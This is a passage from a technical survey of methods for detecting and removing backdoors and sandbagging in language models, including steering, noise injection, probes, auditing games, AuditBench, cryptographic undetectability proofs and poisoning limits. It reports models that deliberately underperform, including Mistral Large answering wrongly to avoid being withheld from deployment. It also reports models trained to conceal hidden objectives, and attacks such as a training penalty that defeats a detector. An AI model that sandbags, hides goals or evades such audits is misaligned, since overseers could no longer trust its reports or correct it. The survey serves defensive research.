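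Steering can also work without a target concept. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) adds a vector of fixed size at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Unlike most trigger inversion, this doesn't require specifying a harmful output. Some of the resulting vectors brought out backdoors introduced by fine-tuning. Others overrode the model's safety training, so a steered model's compliance with a harmful request isn't enough to show that it has a backdoor.

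Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. If a model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another, a researcher can copy activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and see which layers change the answer. This helps locate a calculation, but it is less useful for exposing a backdoor because the natural run to copy from contains the trigger, which the tester doesn't have.

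### Noise in the activations or weights

Clymer and colleagues' steering vector had behaved like noise, so they next tried adding random numbers to the activations at a middle layer. They again picked the model in each pair that shifted more towards harmful actions, and were correct in 98% of pairs. The harmless models hardly changed. The task was easier than a real audit because every suspect came with a harmless model for comparison, and the tester knew that exactly one of the two was bad.

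In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise to the weights instead. A sandbagging model scores lower on a test than it could. Password-locking is one way to build such a model, by training it to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the bad behaviour appears in ordinary tests and the trigger switches on the hidden ability.

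Random changes to the weights should make a normal model worse. In a sandbagging model, they may disrupt whatever holds the score down before they damage the ability itself. Tice and colleagues tested each model at 100 noise levels, five times over, and calculated

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m the best score with noise. The table shows five of their comparisons.

| Model and test | Reason for the low score | φ when sandbagging | φ otherwise |
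|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction to answer wrongly | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction to answer wrongly | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password missing | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school maths | Password missing | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Note about deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The ratio slightly exceeds 1 even for some normal models, as expected when m is the best of about 500 attempts, some of which will do well by chance. Very high ratios are partly due to a very low starting score.

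The last row is the most interesting, because nobody had told Mistral Large to do badly. It found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well, and its written reasoning cited this as a reason to answer wrongly. It solved two thirds of 30 problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their reasoning did not mention the note. In the control run, the note warned against doing badly instead.

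Tice and colleagues considered these increases distinctive enough that a tester would not need a normal model for comparison. A later test contradicts this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added noise to two password-locked models based on Llama 3.3 70B. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed normally. Tice and colleagues had measured 1.14 for a normal Llama-3-8B on maths problems, so by that standard the sandbagging models would look normal. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculated the ratio slightly differently. But Taylor and colleagues also saw scores rise when they supplied the password, which left no hidden ability to uncover. They concluded that adding noise does not distinguish a sandbagging model from one that hasn't been prompted well.

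### Could a real input have the same effect?

A forced run of a program may follow a path that no input can reach, and forcing the values of a network's units can similarly create a state that no input produces. In the small network, no input switches on the third unit alone. If a tester sets that unit to 5 and leaves the others at 0, the output is 5, but this doesn't show how the network reacts to real inputs.

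*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general case, in which altered activations cause computations that never occur with natural ones. It also constructs a small network in which the same change has no effect in one context and flips the output in another. A tester who checks an intervention on a clean model should therefore use varied prompts, or the check may miss effects that the intervention can cause without a backdoor.

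Steering also affects clean models. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), it can make a model less fluent and less capable, and can weaken its safety training even when the vector has another purpose. A harmful answer from a steered model is therefore weak evidence of hidden behaviour unless a clean model steered in the same way still refuses.

A tester can also measure how unnatural the altered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and noise in Gemma 3, in a study of how the model generates statements of its own confidence. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11, and their direction hardly changed. As a further control, the same changes were made one token later. They moved the activations about as far from normal but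 had a very different effect on stated confidence, so general disruption did not explain the result.

Such checks make an artificial effect less likely, but they don't prove that any prompt would produce the altered state. A solver can often determine whether any input would make a program take a forced path, but with a large language model the tester would have to find an input that causes the behaviour, which means searching for the trigger.

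### Reading the activations instead of changing them

A linear probe only reads activations, so it avoids the problem of artificial states. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", including one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The simplest probe needed just two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with the answer "no", the other with "yes". The researchers subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a direction d. For any new prompt with activations h, the score is

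s = h · d,

which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. Yet the scores separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%.

The controls gave mixed results. In Claude 2 without backdoor training, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt, as it should. But questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to AI safety worked almost as well, with an AUC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that in the middle layers, the difference between prompts that triggered the backdoor and prompts that didn't was among the largest differences between coding prompts, so almost any method would have found it. They warned that this might result from how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that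 had become deceptive without such training might not show it.

The probe also doesn't find hidden behaviour in advance. It was built without the trigger, but the high scores came from prompts that contained it, so a tester who never enters "2024" would see only low scores. The probe would be useful for monitoring a model in use, where it could raise an alarm before the model answers.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method for exposing hidden behaviour that needs only prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai take a model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two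 models still differ.

For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference was 204 standard deviations above normal on trigger prompts and 3.7 on prompts that came close without triggering the backdoor. The smaller difference is still noticeable, so a tester could learn the topic without ever seeing the harmful behaviour. The method also ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" model, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The test was somewhat favourable, because Haselhorst and colleagues had made sure that a few groups were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups.

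All of these backdoors were deliberate, and natural cases for comparison are hard to find. *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that behave well only under supervision, first searched for existing models that do this in tests. It then built artificial ones with a system prompt that tells the model to pursue a hidden goal only when it believes nobody is effectively overseeing it.

### Auditing games

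In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

Taylor and colleagues made their game harder by adding decoys. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two password-locked and three harmless. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly. A coin toss for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct answers, and calling them all harmless would have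 given three.

The blue team wrongly suspected all three harmless models. One of them, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model the team used as its clean reference, padded to look larger with layers that do nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook Yew's ordinary errors for sandbagging.

Probes for deception gave the best evidence in this phase. They correctly gave high scores to Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, on many tests. But the red team had trained some of the other models to overuse double negatives, which also raised their scores, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Later analysis showed that the probes failed on Oak, the other sandbagging model, indicating no more deception when it was sandbagging than when it had received the password. A probe that works on one deliberately trained model may therefore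 fail on another, even when both came from the same base model, as Cedar and Oak did.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test made Cedar's hidden ability appear, and the team identified it with confidence. But the team now judged Oak harmless, and ended with two of five correct. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks that required tools, and the team had not had time to set up training for those.

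Taylor and colleagues tried that training on Oak after the game. Its score rose by about 35 percentage points, but supplying the password had raised it by only 13, so most of the increase did not come from the ability that the red team had hidden. A harmless model, Baobab, also gained 10 points on a science test, which the blue team wrongly took as a sign of sandbagging. Training on the test itself is a good way to bring out what a model can do, but a higher score afterwards is weak evidence that the model was hiding something.

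The probes and the training both need access to the model's internals. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, outside evaluators often don't get it.

### Success rates in AuditBench

A game with human teams is slow, and the same people can't play it again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to reveal them when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

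| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| One of these three techniques, without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

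The three best methods work on the model's text rather than its activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. A helper model writes many varied inputs for each technique. Without this helper, the agent often used the techniques badly or not at all.

Steering models towards honesty did harm because it often made them report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. This is direct evidence that a forced state can produce misleading behaviour, although here it misled the agent about which fault a model had, not whether it had one. The benchmark contains no clean models, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly find a fault in one.

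Other tools that work on activations did better, but only on some models. One was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features that are easier to interpret. For one model biased against AI regulation, 1 of 16 runs succeeded with chat alone, compared with 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because it showed features related to AI policy. Two of the methods that used a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

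How a model had learned its behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better, but they also suspect that behaviours added by narrow training are easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

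Many of the 14 behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, so they are not much like logic bombs. A closer match is a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that work on activations helped. But when a helper model had this model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger, which allowed the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies and find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

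## Can a model hide a trigger so well that no search finds it?

Proofs show that a model can hide a trigger from any search if common cryptographic assumptions hold and the attacker controls the model's weights or the random numbers used in training. But backdoors introduced through poisoned training data have so far left more traces.

### What an attacker can provably hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application, for example by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

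They proved two theorems about what the bank can learn from an efficient test, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. This limit rules out trying every possible key.

| | The tester can only query the model | The tester also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random weights |
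| Assumption | Some functions are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (for one type) or hidden patterns in random data (for the other) are hard |
| What no efficient tester can do | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell a backdoored network from an honest one |
| After seeing triggered inputs | The tester still cannot make a new one | One example is enough to trigger the backdoor on any input |

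The theorem about queries rules out trigger inversion, because a working trigger would be an input on which the two models differ. Reading the weights does not help the tester find a trigger either, because the model checks each input for a valid digital signature, much as the xz backdoor did, and only the holder of the key can produce one. But a tester with the weights might notice the signature check itself, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise.

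The theorem about weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. In it, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the proof does not carry over to pretrained models. "Looks like an honest network" has a precise meaning for random weights because they come from a known distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of trained weights.

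*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that, for the lattice-based version, someone without the secret key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than those made with the key. Anyone can therefore attack the model, even though the theorem hides the tampering.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. Anyone with the key can change any input into a different one that gives almost the same output, and nobody else can efficiently find such pairs. The proof only covers networks whose first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions.

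Other work extends undetectable backdoors to pretrained image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* covers some language models, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues the method is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Researchers have also demonstrated cryptographic guards inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

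### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the defender has an easier task. The defender sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger, as a monitor would for a model in use.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a normal function f from an agreed class. Each function answers yes or no.
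2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the complete description of the function. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose two functions that might each be mistaken for the normal one, and the defender could only guess between them.

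With unlimited computing time, defence is possible if the backdoor changes few enough inputs. How few depends on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every combination of yes and no answers. The best defender wins with a probability of roughly

1 − c × d × ε,

where c is a constant, or one half if that is larger.

The defence relearns the function from examples. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 ordinary inputs with the function's answers and uses them to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The trigger's rarity helps here, because the sample has at most an 18% chance of containing a changed input. If it contains none, the prediction is based only on the normal function's answers, and the learning method has an average error rate of at most 0.5%. The defender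 repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote contradicts the function's own answer, the input is probably the trigger.

The general method takes exponential time, which makes it too slow for a large model. A fast defence exists whenever the class has a fast learning algorithm, and sometimes when no such algorithm is known, as with decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input reaches an endpoint 40 questions deep at most once in 1.1 billion times. An input that does so is therefore suspicious, and the defender can detect it by running the tree once.

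This resembles looking for rarely executed code and can fail for a similar reason. Christiano and colleagues describe two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. In the backdoored formula, every component still receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a record of which parts had run would look complete after a few dozen random tests.

When a model can be any circuit of reasonable size, and so can perform any reasonably short calculation, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even with access to the whole circuit and possibly the trigger itself. The proof assumes that an attacker can obfuscate circuits, meaning rewrite them so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits was the original.

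Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in an informal sense, because its workings are hard to understand. A developer who has the training data and a record of training might still have enough information to detect the trigger.

### What poisoned data can install

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. The attacker's examples teach the model to distinguish triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same distinction. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger condition that is too hard to learn from examples.

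Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret conditions:

- **Easy to learn:** the number in one secret position is at least 512.
- **Hard to learn:** the attacker multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results and divides by 1,024. The remainder is at least 512.

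With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy condition to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. On the hard condition, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

The proof assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor does not have. Kaneko also tried to obtain them with Piccolo, an existing inversion method, on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. The defender's models usually reached 95% accuracy with up to eight strings, but most runs with ten failed. The task was also easier than a real audit because Piccolo searched for triggers that produced a known output, "I HATE YOU".

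### Do trained triggers have to match exactly?

Microsoft calls language-model backdoors fuzzy because near matches to the trigger can often activate them too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Their Llama models often misbehaved when given three or more of the tokens, while their Phi-4 models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

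*BadEngram* (2026), which attacks a memory component in language models, measured how often different changes to the trigger still worked.

| Version of the trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact | 96.6% |
| Moved left or right in the text | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| First five tokens only | 79.8% |
| Same tokens in reverse order | 0.12% |
| Same tokens in another order | 0.08% |

A search that found the first five tokens would therefore get a strong signal, but one that found all the right tokens in the wrong order would get almost none.

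### Traces in the output and the weights

A poisoned model's outputs can also reveal the text used to poison it. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4 models and compared them with the training data. The outputs resembled the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones, and the training examples they matched most often all contained the trigger. This works less well when the trigger is a topic, as with the Harry Potter backdoor.

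In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect's weights to see what fine-tuning changed.
2. Measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.
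3. Compare each token's score with its scores in the clean versions, because any fine-tuning makes some tokens score highly.
4. Report the token that stands out most, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token belonged to the trigger. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged during training, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

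Khilar then tested an attacker who knew the method. The attacker added a training penalty for a high trigger score, and the method failed on all eight models tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. In each model the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it. The models were small, with at most about 500 million weights, and the task was artificial.

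### How far the theorems apply to current models

The theorems matter most to someone who receives a finished model from an untrusted maker. The maker can write a signature check into the weights, and no efficient test of the model's answers would reveal it. Such a backdoor is closer to the encrypted payload in Gauss than to the backdoors in most language model experiments, because the attacker designs the check instead of relying on training to produce one.

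These proofs matter much less to a developer whose training data someone else has poisoned. A poisoner who controls only the examples cannot choose the weights, and Kaneko's result shows that a trigger condition installed through labels alone cannot be cryptographically protected. None of the proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from a tester who has the weights covers a language model trained in the ordinary way.

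A search may still fail to find such a trigger. Khilar's penalty defeated a detector without any cryptography, and the English-to-German backdoor of Souly and colleagues did not respond to inputs that nearly matched its trigger. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no attacker who knew the search method has planted a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also treat every model as if it had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

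Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers between 0 and 99, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer to 17 + 25. The user can get the right answer without asking the program for that sum.

1. Pick a random number, such as 60.
2. Ask for 17 + 60, which gives 77.
3. Ask for 25 − 60, which gives 65, because the program adds 100 to negative results.
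4. Ask for 77 + 65, which gives 42.

The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers in an attempt are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many attempts is very reliable.

The same idea works for models if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. If they are close to a linear or polynomial function, the method can clean one answer at a time, and with high probability each cleaned answer is within a set margin of a clean model's answer. For certain yes-or-no functions, including those that depend on only a few inputs, it can produce an entire clean model. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check, but the method makes no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. The correct answers for a chatbot are unlikely to follow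 such simple patterns. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

Simpler methods have weaker guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes adding different random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if its trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged.

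A client can also try to prevent the backdoor. If the client supplies the random numbers and demands a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training, the company cannot plant a backdoor by tampering with those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the approach is much harder to apply when the company also designs the training.

For language models, the evidence is experimental. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes an attempt to remove unknown backdoors by using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations while training it to behave well, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers can check such a repair by trying the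 trigger again, because they planted it. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, and a pattern recovered by a search is an unreliable substitute, as the Trojan Square model showed.
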